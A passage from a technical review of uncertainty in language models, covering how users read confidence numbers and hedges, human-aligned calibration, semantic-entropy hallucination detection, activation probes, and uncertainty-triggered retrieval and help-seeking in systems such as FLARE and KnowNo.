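Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29, who gave conflicting explanations of what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, and others as how closely the answer followed its source. One participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

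These readings lead to different actions. Suppose a chatbot gives an answer containing ten claims and marks it "85% confident". Someone who reads this as the chance that the answer is right may accept it for a recipe but check it for a drug dose. Someone who reads it as the share of claims that are right will expect one or two false ones and look for them. Someone who reads it as faithfulness to the source still has to ask whether the source is reliable, and someone who thinks the system has verified the answer won't check it at all. Calibration supports only the first reading. Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, which may make this confusion harder to notice.

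People also interpret words of doubt in different ways. When Kim and colleagues asked people why the system had hedged, most said it couldn't answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was trying to appear thoughtful or avoid liability. People blamed the AI's own limits more often after first-person hedges (21%) than after impersonal ones (7%), which they more often put down to conflicting sources or a hard question. That could explain why "I'm not sure" lowered trust in the system more than impersonal hedges did.

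Readers also infer confidence from text that contains no explicit sign of it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared models' internal confidence with readers' confidence in the same answers. With the models' ordinary explanations, readers overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates became better calibrated and they could better tell right answers from wrong ones. These phrases were informative, unlike the random hedges in the medical experiment. The improvement was in readers' beliefs about the answers, which doesn't establish that they would have checked the doubtful ones.

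### When calibrated confidence is not enough

People may be unable to make the best use of a confidence value such as "85%" even when the model is perfectly calibrated and they read the number correctly. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves this for yes-or-no decisions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez wanted to explain an earlier finding by Vodrahalli and colleagues that people sometimes decide better with uncalibrated confidence values than with calibrated ones.

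The difficulty is that people also have their own opinion. Suppose Anna judges whether each of 600 medical statements is true. Before she sees the model's confidence, she has low, medium or high confidence that the statement is true. The model then shows 40%, 50% or 80%. The table gives the number of true statements in each group of 100, using invented figures that follow a construction in the proof.

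| Anna's confidence | Model shows 40% | Model shows 50% | Model shows 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | – | – |
| Medium | 20 | 80 | – |
| High | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The model is perfectly calibrated. Of the 300 statements it puts at 40%, 120 are true; of the 200 at 50%, 100 are true; and of the 100 at 80%, 80 are true. Anna's confidence is also informative, since 20%, 50% and 60% of the statements at her three levels are true.

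Anna would be right most often, 80% of the time, if she accepted the statements in the groups with 80 true ones and rejected the rest. But when the model shows 50%, that means accepting statements she has medium confidence in and rejecting those she has high confidence in. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational person doesn't do this: if she accepts a statement at some levels of confidence, she also accepts it when her own confidence or the model's is higher. Under that assumption, Anna's best rule accepts both groups at 50%, and she is right only 70% of the time. That is still better than the 60% she could get using only the model's number or only her own judgement.

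The model's 50% is an average over two very different groups of statements. It is calibrated across all the statements, but not among those where Anna is already confident. Something like this could happen if the same evidence misleads both Anna and the model.

"Rational" here means only that Anna would follow the table if she had it, including the odd reversal at 50%. The theorem matters because real users have no such table and are unlikely to discover that they should trust a statement less when they feel surer of it.

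### Confidence aligned with the user

The condition that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose instead is called human alignment. It rules out these reversals. If *h* is the person's own confidence and *b* is the model's, then

P(true | *h*, *b*) ≤ P(true | *h*′, *b*′) whenever *h* ≤ *h*′ and *b* ≤ *b*′.

When both the person and the model are more confident, the statement must be at least as likely to be true. If this holds, some rule that never reverses is the best possible rule. A weaker version of the condition allows reversals of up to α, apart from a small share of cases. If a right decision scores 1 point and a wrong one scores 0, the best rule without reversals then loses at most 2.5α points per decision compared with the best possible rule. If α is 0.04, Anna would be right at most 10 percentage points less often than with the best possible rule.

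One way to meet the condition is to calibrate the model separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration. When Anna's confidence is high, the model's 40%, 50% and 80% would become 80%, 20% and 80%, respectively. When it is medium, 40% and 50% would become 20% and 80%, and when it is low, 40% would become 20%. Anna could then accept everything at 80%, reject everything at 20%, and be right 80% of the time. But she would have to report her confidence before the application showed her a number, and developers would need enough answers with known outcomes at each confidence level.

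The first evidence came from existing data on 471 people who dated paintings, detected sarcasm, recognised cities or guessed incomes with advice from a classifier. In all four tasks, people raised their confidence when the classifier's number was higher, whatever they had thought before, as the theory assumes. Recognising cities had the fewest reversals and was the only task where people with advice discriminated better than the classifier alone. But the tasks differ in many other ways, so comparing four of them can't establish that alignment was the cause.

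In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) therefore varied alignment directly. They recruited 703 people to guess the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Players saw 21 of the cards, made a guess, saw the AI's percentage for red, and could then change their guess. The AI's percentages were calibrated by design in the first three groups. In one of these groups, the researchers created poor alignment by biasing which 21 cards players saw. When a pile had more red cards than the AI's percentage indicated, players tended to see too few red cards, and when it had fewer, they tended to see too many. Of the other two groups, one saw unbiased samples and the other saw samples with the opposite bias.

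Players who first guessed the less likely colour ended up choosing the more likely one more often in the two well-aligned groups than in the other groups, by at least 15 percentage points. This comparison mixes two effects, because the biased cards that produced poor alignment also gave players worse information of their own.

A fourth group gives a cleaner test of the remedy. These players saw the same kind of misleading samples as the poorly aligned group, but the researchers had used data from 302 of the participants to recalibrate the AI's numbers for each level of players' initial confidence. Recalibration raised the share of players who ended up choosing the better colour by only about 2 percentage points. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess was right and weak when it was wrong. Recalibration reduced the largest reversal only from 0.20 to 0.12, so a more thorough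 correction might help more.

Ordinary calibration tests would not have revealed the problem, because the poorly aligned group had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the first three groups, at 0.036 compared with 0.055 and 0.090.

People might also learn from experience when to follow an AI. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) analyses how hard this is. If users have four levels of confidence of their own and the AI can show 100 different percentages, a user without alignment may have to learn the right decision for 400 combinations. With perfect alignment, the user only has to learn four thresholds, such as accepting an answer above 70% when unsure and above 40% when fairly sure.

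The extra loss from learning is the total loss compared with someone who knows the best rule from the start. For *H* levels of personal confidence, *B* values the AI can show and *T* decisions, this extra loss can grow at least in proportion to √(*H* × *B* × *T*) in the worst case. Under perfect alignment, a simple algorithm keeps it to the order of √(*H* × *T* × log *T*), regardless of *B*. In simulations with data from earlier experiments, an algorithm that assumed alignment could learn with less extra loss even when alignment was imperfect.

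The learners in these simulations were algorithms that received the right answer after every decision. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug rarely gets such feedback. A chatbot's answer also usually contains more than one yes-or-no claim, and neither the theory nor the card game covers such answers.

### Changing the number to suit the reader

A simpler adjustment corrects for how people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a theory of how people judge risks, small probabilities feel larger than they are and large ones feel smaller. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) used a standard formula with a value fitted to Americans, under which 90% feels like about 79% and 10% like about 17%. They then reversed the distortion, so the system would show a true chance of 79% as about 90%, which should feel like 79%.

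They tested this with a small neural network that predicted rain and loan repayments. Calibrating the network reduced its ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but calibration alone did not make people's decisions follow the predictions more closely. With the correction for perception added, decisions followed the predictions significantly more closely than with any other display. Reported trust was the same for every display, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the effect.

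People who follow the numbers more closely don't necessarily make better decisions. A 30% chance of rain may be a good reason to move a wedding indoors but not to cancel a walk. The correction also makes the displayed number wrong for anyone who takes it literally, such as a user who puts it into the rule for deciding whether to check an answer.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) found a benefit from the opposite adjustment in a teaching experiment. In it, 300 novices estimated the chance that white blood cells in pictures were cancerous, practising with an image classifier that was right 94% of the time. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. A second group saw well-calibrated probabilities, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the predicted category.

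Afterwards, all three groups judged new pictures without the AI. Only the group that had seen the cautious numbers had become better calibrated, meaning better at judging how often they were right. Their calibration error (a component of the Brier score, where 0 is perfect) was about 0.04 instead of 0.06. They had mostly learned to give fewer extreme estimates. Accuracy at recognising cancerous cells rose by 3 to 4 percentage points in every group, with no clear difference between groups.

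## Flagging invented answers by sampling the model several times

An application can also measure a model's uncertainty by asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers. The answers should agree if the model has learned the fact, and will often differ if it is guessing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that was asked for the target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The paper calls such errors confabulations, meaning claims that are wrong and also arbitrary, in that an irrelevant detail like the random seed can change them.

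*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which groups the sampled answers by meaning so that differences in wording don't count as uncertainty. Nakkiran and colleagues later also grouped answers by meaning to study calibration.

### From samples to a score

The application first samples several answers, usually ten. It then puts two answers in the same group if each entails (logically implies) the other in the context of the question. Either a smaller model trained to recognise entailment or a general language model can do the grouping. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found that their entailment model was right about 93% of the time on one set of questions and 96% on another.

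Next, the application adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescales the totals to sum to 1, and computes

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(group) × log₂ *p*(group).

The application groups the sampled answers by meaning and flags the answer if the entropy over the groups is above a threshold. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three separate texts is 1.36 bits. Grouping the first two, which mean the same thing, gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the token probabilities aren't available, the application can use each group's share of the samples as its probability. Farquhar and colleagues found that this "discrete" version worked about as well.

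### The original tests

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a base model with 30 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a given passage. When the model got a trivia question wrong, its ten samples contained 3.9 different meanings on average, compared with 1.9 when it was right. Counting the meanings alone had an AUROC of 0.79 on the trivia questions, so the number of different meanings provided much of the signal on those questions.

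Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, including trivia, biomedical questions and school maths. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy without grouping. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.687.

Long texts need extra steps, because two samples of a biography may differ only in which facts they mention. For 21 short biographies by GPT-4, the researchers had a language model split each text into claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times, and the researchers averaged the semantic entropy over each claim's questions. Across 150 claims, this average identified the false ones better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was true.

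### Better settings and a cheaper rival

Farquhar and colleagues didn't find the method particularly sensitive to how they sampled the answers, but Lamb and colleagues did. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, discrete semantic entropy on trivia questions had an AUROC of 0.755 at a temperature of 1, the setting in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. The AUROC rose to 0.833 at a temperature of 0.5, which Kuhn and colleagues had used, and to 0.849 at a temperature fitted on solved examples. On questions about a passage, the AUROCs at the same three settings were 0.590, 0.653 and 0.707.

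The number of samples seems to matter less. In Lamb and colleagues' tests of confidence over meanings, going from 5 to 25 samples barely changed discrimination, but calibration improved up to about ten samples. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a Bayesian estimator of semantic entropy that needed 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance.

For short answers, sampling may not be necessary. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, computed entropy over the 100 most probable options for the first token of the answer that carries content. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 factual questions. First-token entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for the share of ten samples that meant the same as the main answer. The difference was statistically significant in three of the six combinations of model and question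 set. Combining the two signals raised the AUROC by only 0.021 over first-token entropy alone.

Grouping by meaning barely helped in this test either, because short answers leave little room for different wordings. Counting samples with exactly the same text scored 0.791. The shortcut of using only the first word could easily fail on the sentence-length answers that Farquhar and colleagues studied, since the first word of a full sentence may have nothing to do with the fact in question.

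### A study of very small models

Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, reports that sampling still worked in a case where token probabilities seemed useless. The study tested models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. In 32 of 35 combinations of model pair and question set, the average token entropy was below 0.01 bits. Nearly every token had a probability above 0.999, in both wrong and right answers.

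In one example, a Qwen model answered "D" with a token entropy of zero, although the right answer was B. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C. D has a share of 0.4 and the other three letters have 0.2 each, so the semantic entropy is

0.4 × log₂(1/0.4) + 3 × 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) = 0.529 + 1.393 = 1.922 bits.

The highest possible value for five samples is 2.32 bits. Mudgal had set the threshold at 1.343, the average for questions that the model answered correctly in a small calibration set. The system therefore passed the question to a larger Qwen model, which answered B.

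This example is hard to believe as described. If every token has a probability above 0.999, a sampled five-token answer will differ from the most probable answer less than 0.5% of the time. The chance that three or more of five samples differ is then around one in a million, and Mudgal's sampling temperature of 0.7 makes it even smaller. Either the samples and the token entropy came from different prompts or settings, or one of the measurements was faulty.

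The results were mixed. Mudgal compared seven methods, and using semantic entropy to decide which questions to pass to the larger model was the most accurate in 13 of the 35 combinations, while using only the small model was the most accurate in 11. The average change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 26, depending on the pair of models. A SmolLM2 model gained 26 points when paired with Phi-3.5-mini but only 3 when paired with a larger SmolLM2, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the quality of the larger model.

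Each combination had only 20 to 50 questions, and some of the starting scores were far below chance. On a test with two options per question, where guessing would score about 50%, the small Qwen model scored 5% to 8% and a Llama model scored 0%. The scoring program probably failed to find an answer in much of their output. If so, part of the gain may come from larger models writing answers in the expected format. The study is therefore weak evidence that small models' token probabilities carry no information.

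### Errors that every sample repeats

One of Mudgal's models, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, kept giving the same wrong answers. Its semantic entropy stayed near zero, which gave the system no signal to pass its questions on. Farquhar and colleagues had said that their method could not detect such errors. A model that has learned a common misconception can repeat it in every sample.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all meant the same as the model's wrong main answer. They then tested each signal on equal numbers of self-consistent and varying errors, mixed with correct answers. The table gives the AUROC range across four models and two question sets.

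| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, with a second model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was almost certain to do poorly on this test, since the researchers selected errors that did not vary between samples. The drop in the other signals is more informative, because token probability doesn't depend on comparing samples and was still close to chance on these errors.

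Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much rarer with size, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Sampling would therefore miss a larger share of larger models' errors.

A second model can help because it often makes different mistakes. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore fed the first model's answer to a second model and trained a classifier on the second model's activations. The second model reads the answer but doesn't have to write one.

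### Questions with several good answers

Semantic entropy can also be high when none of the answers is wrong. A model asked for the capital of Georgia might answer "Tbilisi" half the time and "Atlanta" the other half. The entropy is 1 bit, although each answer is right for one reading of the question. A model asked to name a French city might say "Paris" five times, "Lyon" three times and "Marseille" twice. Every answer is acceptable, but the entropy is 1.49 bits, which is above Mudgal's threshold.

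*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared uncertainty scores on three kinds of question, including those with one right answer and those with several. The distribution of scores differed across the three kinds, even though the answers had similar lengths. A threshold tuned on single-answer trivia may therefore produce many false alarms on open questions.

The grouping can cause false alarms too. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model said a television service had launched "in 1998" in one sample and "on 1 October 1998" in others. The year doesn't entail the exact date, so the method put the answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. Looser grouping would avoid this, but it could merge answers when the exact date matters.

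### How much of the signal is answer length?

Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, so a signal can look good just because it rises with length. The marking method can exaggerate this effect. Many tests, including Kuhn and colleagues' main one, marked an answer as right if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, in the same order. If the reference is "Paris", the nine-word answer "The capital of France is the city of Paris" scores only 0.2, so it counts as wrong.

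Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that random marking errors only add noise to the AUROC, while errors that correlate with an uncertainty signal favour some methods over others. They compared eight uncertainty methods using seven ways of marking answers. Answer length alone was competitive under word-overlap measures but ranked last when a language model marked the answers. The model's marks agreed better with human judgements of 450 answers.

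*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports how much detection scores changed with the method used to mark answers right or wrong. For a Mistral model on one set of questions, the AUROC of average token probability (measured as perplexity) fell from 0.852 with ROUGE-L marking to 0.584 with a model as judge. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729. Length remained a fairly strong signal even with the model judge, which is the better marking method. When the prompt included solved examples, the average length of ten samples scored 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, against 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy.

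*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of similar length from three newer models that reason before answering, Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral. Across all answers, length alone had an average AUROC of 0.686, slightly better than semantic entropy from ten samples, at 0.678. The researchers then sorted the answers into ten groups by length and computed the AUROC within each group. Length fell to 0.524, while semantic entropy fell only to 0.660, so most of semantic entropy's signal did not come from length. But average token entropy from a single run scored 0.659 in the same comparison, so the extra samples added almost nothing.

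*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) gives further reason to doubt that length explains everything. On a dataset with widely varying answer lengths, the share of one model's answers containing invented material rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest, yet the uncertainty scores showed no recurring dependence on length. Length is also a legitimate warning sign if longer answers are wrong more often. A developer should check that a detector does better than a token count before paying for ten samples.

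### Detectors that read internal activity

A model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading the text and choosing a token, can contain information about errors that the final probabilities don't show. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes small classifiers that predict semantic entropy from activations and, once trained, don't require sampling several answers. Because they predict semantic entropy, they should share its weakness on errors the model repeats across samples.

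In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead trained probes to recognise invented names, dates and citations. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for the details in long answers and label each one as supported or not. They then used these labels to train a linear probe, which scores every token from 0 to 1 using a weighted sum of activations from a late layer. A stronger version also trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model itself. The table shows AUROC for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

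| Signal | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes had not been trained on the medical or maths questions, so their results on them are more encouraging than those of Farquhar and colleagues, whose trained classifier got worse on unfamiliar questions, or Gros and Devanbu, whose probes lost most of their advantage on unfamiliar code. The training data seems to matter a lot. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

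An AUROC of 0.90 still leaves many mistakes. In long factual answers, the best probe caught 72% of the invented details when set to wrongly flag 10% of the supported ones. If an answer contains 50 details and 10 are invented, the probe flags about 7 of those and 4 supported ones. If only 2 are invented, it flags 1 or 2 of them and about 5 supported ones, so most of the flags are wrong. When the researchers used the probes to stop doubtful answers to short factual questions, reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. They don't consider the probes reliable enough for production.

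The labels were also imperfect. Claude found 81% of the errors the researchers had planted in a test set and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The probes also don't directly target false links between real things, such as crediting a real book to a real author who didn't write it. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network and reports better detection, but a better classifier doesn't correct errors in the labels it is trained on.

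Braun and colleagues use a model's activations to help estimate its uncertainty, without needing labels. They start with words for doubt and for certainty, and work backwards through the model to find which activation patterns make it more likely to produce each word. Subtracting the certainty patterns from the doubt patterns gives four directions, for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. They then measure how strongly the activations point in these directions when the model finishes reasoning, and multiply the result by the average token entropy.

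The resulting score had an average AUROC of 0.711, or about 0.69 among answers of similar length, compared with 0.66 for semantic entropy. Applying the same measurement to every token also shows where different kinds of doubt appear. When the researchers strengthened one of the directions, the model's answers became hesitant even on simple questions, which is evidence that the directions affect its behaviour. However, the gain in detecting wrong answers is modest, and nobody has yet shown that the four labels help users decide what to do.

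### The cost of extra runs

Computing semantic entropy from ten samples requires eleven answers if the application also generates a main answer to show the user. Gabriel and Wang's method needs only the main answer, so it generates about an eleventh as much text. In Mudgal's study, five samples and an occasional call to a larger model used about 640 tokens per question, compared with 2 to 120 for a single answer.

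| Method | Extra answers to generate | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| First-token entropy | none | probabilities of the top tokens |
| Semantic entropy, short answer | about ten | entailment checks |
| Semantic entropy, long text | three per question about each claim | splitting the text, writing questions, entailment checks |
| Probe on activations | none | access to activations, labelled training data |
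| Probe with a second model | none | activations from both models, labelled training data, one reading by the second model |
| Braun and colleagues' score | none | access to activations, a one-off analysis of each model |

Entailment checks usually take less compute than generating the samples. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but the application only needs to compare each new answer with one member of each existing group. Kuhn and colleagues also used an entailment model much smaller than the model that wrote the answers. Sampling takes the most compute with models that reason at length, because every sample repeats the reasoning. Sampling makes more sense for short, important answers from a model whose activations and token probabilities the developer can't read.

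## Pausing to search for documents or ask a person

An application can also respond to an uncertainty signal before it finishes an answer or action, by searching for documents or asking the user. It can search for facts that documents record, such as which university Joe Biden attended, but it has to ask about things only the user knows, such as which of two bowls on a counter they want in the microwave. FLARE (2023) searches for documents when it is uncertain, and KnowNo (2023) asks a person.

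### Searching in the middle of an answer

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built FLARE for long answers, where it may only become clear halfway through which facts the model needs. It runs on an ordinary model, in their case OpenAI's GPT-3.5, without further training:

1. The system searches with the user's question, and the model writes the first sentence using the documents found.
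2. The model drafts the next sentence without documents.
3. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, the system keeps the sentence.
4. Otherwise, the system turns the draft into a search query, and the model rewrites the sentence with the new documents in its prompt.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until the answer is complete.

The draft makes a good query because it shows what the model is about to discuss, but it may contain the error that the search is meant to correct. Suppose the model drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania". He attended the University of Delaware, so searching for the whole sentence could bring up misleading documents about Pennsylvania. FLARE can drop all tokens with a probability below a second threshold, β, which might leave "Joe Biden attended". It can also have another model turn each doubtful phrase into a question, such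 as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" Both methods worked about equally well.

The table gives the main score for each task. Questions are scored by the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference answers, and summaries by an automatic rating of factual consistency.

| Task | No search | One search at the start | Search before every sentence, using the previous one | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
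| Questions that combine several facts | 28.2 | 39.4 | 39.0 | 51.0 |
| Yes-or-no common-sense questions | 72.9 | 68.6 | 71.0 | 77.3 |
| Ambiguous questions | 33.8 | 40.0 | 39.9 | 41.3 |
| Summaries from web pages | 47.1 | 52.4 | 52.6 | 53.4 |

The large gain on the first task came mostly from the choice of query. When the system searched before every sentence, using the draft of the next sentence instead of the previous sentence raised the score from 39.0 to 48.8. Dropping low-probability tokens from the query raised it to 51.0. The threshold θ mainly reduced the number of searches, since accuracy stopped improving once the system searched for about 60% of sentences. On the common-sense questions, accuracy fell when it searched for more than half of sentences, probably because unnecessary documents interfered with the model's answers. The other gains are less certain. On the common-sense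 questions, FLARE answered ten more of the 229 questions correctly than the model did without searching.

Jiang and colleagues chose the probability threshold θ on separate examples, using 0.4 for the common-sense questions and 0.8 for the other tasks. Neither value corresponds to a particular chance of error. Because any token below θ triggers a search, longer sentences also trigger searches much more often. If each token has an independent 5% chance of falling below θ, a 20-token sentence triggers a search 64% of the time, and many of the low-probability tokens will be harmless choices of wording.

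### Compared with always searching

The obvious alternative is to search for every question, which needs no uncertainty signal. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 ways of deciding when to search, using a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and 500 questions from each of six datasets. In one of the simplest, the model answers without documents, and a small classifier then uses the highest token entropy in the answer to decide whether to search. The table shows the percentage of outputs that contained the right answer, with the average number of searches per question in brackets. Questions in the last three datasets require combining facts from several documents.

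| Question set | Never search | Always search once | Entropy trigger | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 65.0 (0.22) | 64.8 (1.39) |
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 50.6 (0.73) | 45.0 (2.07) |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.2 (1.00) | 23.8 (2.08) |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 37.6 (0.95) | 42.4 (2.85) |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.4 (0.99) | 37.2 (4.07) |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 (1.00) | 9.0 (3.10) |

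On TriviaQA, the entropy trigger was more accurate than always searching and needed about a fifth of the searches. On the last four sets, it set off a search for nearly every question. The model had already written an answer before each of those searches, so it ran about twice per question. Always searching would have been about as accurate on those sets with only one run per question.

On MuSiQue, the model was wrong about 90% of the time with or without documents, so its uncertainty was justified but searching didn't help. A trigger should ideally predict whether a search will improve the answer, not just whether the answer is wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also warns that standard uncertainty measures may fail to rise when retrieved documents contradict the model's answer.

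A system can also decide whether to search by checking how well several sampled answers agree. In *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?* (2025), the best measure of this kind scored 0.561 for word overlap with the reference answers, compared with 0.552 for always searching, and needed about half as many searches. But if a search takes little time or compute, generating several answers to decide whether to run one may use more than it saves.

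### Thresholds that control the number of searches

*QuCo-RAG* (2025) argues that thresholds on a model's internal signals have no clear meaning, and uses statistics from the model's training text instead. Calibration can also give a threshold a meaning. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested this with Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA. After each answer, they asked the model whether the answer was correct and measured its confidence as the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the confidence was below a threshold, the system searched, answered again and kept the answer with the higher confidence.

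Most of the original model's confidence values were close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased the share of questions that triggered a search from 25% to 31%. Xie and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on examples that included its own correct answers, which reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA from 0.255 to 0.050. After fine-tuning, the same change in threshold increased the share from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the system searched for 58% of questions and accuracy rose by 18.75 percentage points, compared with 19.75 when it searched for every question.

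The main benefit of fine-tuning was control over the number of searches. When each model searched for about 20% of questions, the original gained 7.9 points and the fine-tuned one 8.3, so the fine-tuned model was only slightly better at choosing which questions to search for.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, 2026) trained a model to write a confidence *p* after its answer. The reward was 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance *q* of being right, the expected reward is 2*pq* − *p*², which is highest when *p* = *q*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. They compared this stated confidence with other triggers on 2,500 questions from five sets.

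| Method | Questions with a search | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 25.9% |
| Always search | 100% | 28.4% |
| FLARE | 99.0% | 20.8% |
| DRAGIN, which ignores common words such as "the" | 76.8% | 32.7% |
| Trained confidence | 48.1% | 41.6% |

FLARE searched for almost every question, as one would expect from a rule that triggers a search on any improbable token. Its trigger therefore can't be the reason it did so much worse than always searching. The difference must come from its queries or from how the model used the documents.

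Better decisions about when to search, which Guo and colleagues credit for the success of trained confidence, can't fully explain it. On Natural Questions, the trained model searched for 25% of questions and got 52.4% right, while the untrained model got 29.2% right without searching and 25.4% when it always searched. For better timing alone to explain the gain, nearly every search would have had to fix an answer that the untrained model got wrong without searching. The training probably also improved the answers, or at least their format. A fair test would include the trained model's accuracy when it searches for every question.

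Many commercial assistants now decide when to search, and they differ widely in how often they do. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT searched the web for 14% of 1,000 prompts and Claude for 83% of the same prompts. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage, 2026) tested five commercial models on well-known facts and on news from after their training. Mistral Small searched for 20% of the news questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for over 90% of the news questions and 1% of the questions about well-known facts. Both did worse when the news questions contained no explicit reference to time, so they were partly reacting to the wording of the questions rather than to gaps in their knowledge.

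Developers can also use uncertainty to train a model to decide when to search. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) reports that a model trained this way made 7% fewer searches overall than an earlier method, with about 21% fewer on simple questions and 7% more on questions that combine several facts.

### A robot that asks which bowl

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed KnowNo for robots that plan with a language model. The model, Google's PaLM-2L, is given a description of the objects in view and an instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave", and it generates four possible next steps. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", then shuffles the options, labels them A to E and prompts the model to choose the right one. Each option's score is the probability the model assigns to its letter.

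Using the letters avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend on the sentence's length. In a simulation with vague quantities such as "a few blocks", the robot asked for help 79% of the time when it used the letters and every time with sentence probabilities.

KnowNo keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks a person. The threshold comes from conformal prediction, which uses a set of solved examples to limit the average error rate.

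Suppose the designers accept a failure rate ε of 20% and have nine solved examples (real applications need far more). The model gave the right options these probabilities:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.35, 0.10.

Subtracting each from 1 gives a score for how badly the model did on that example:

0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.65, 0.90.

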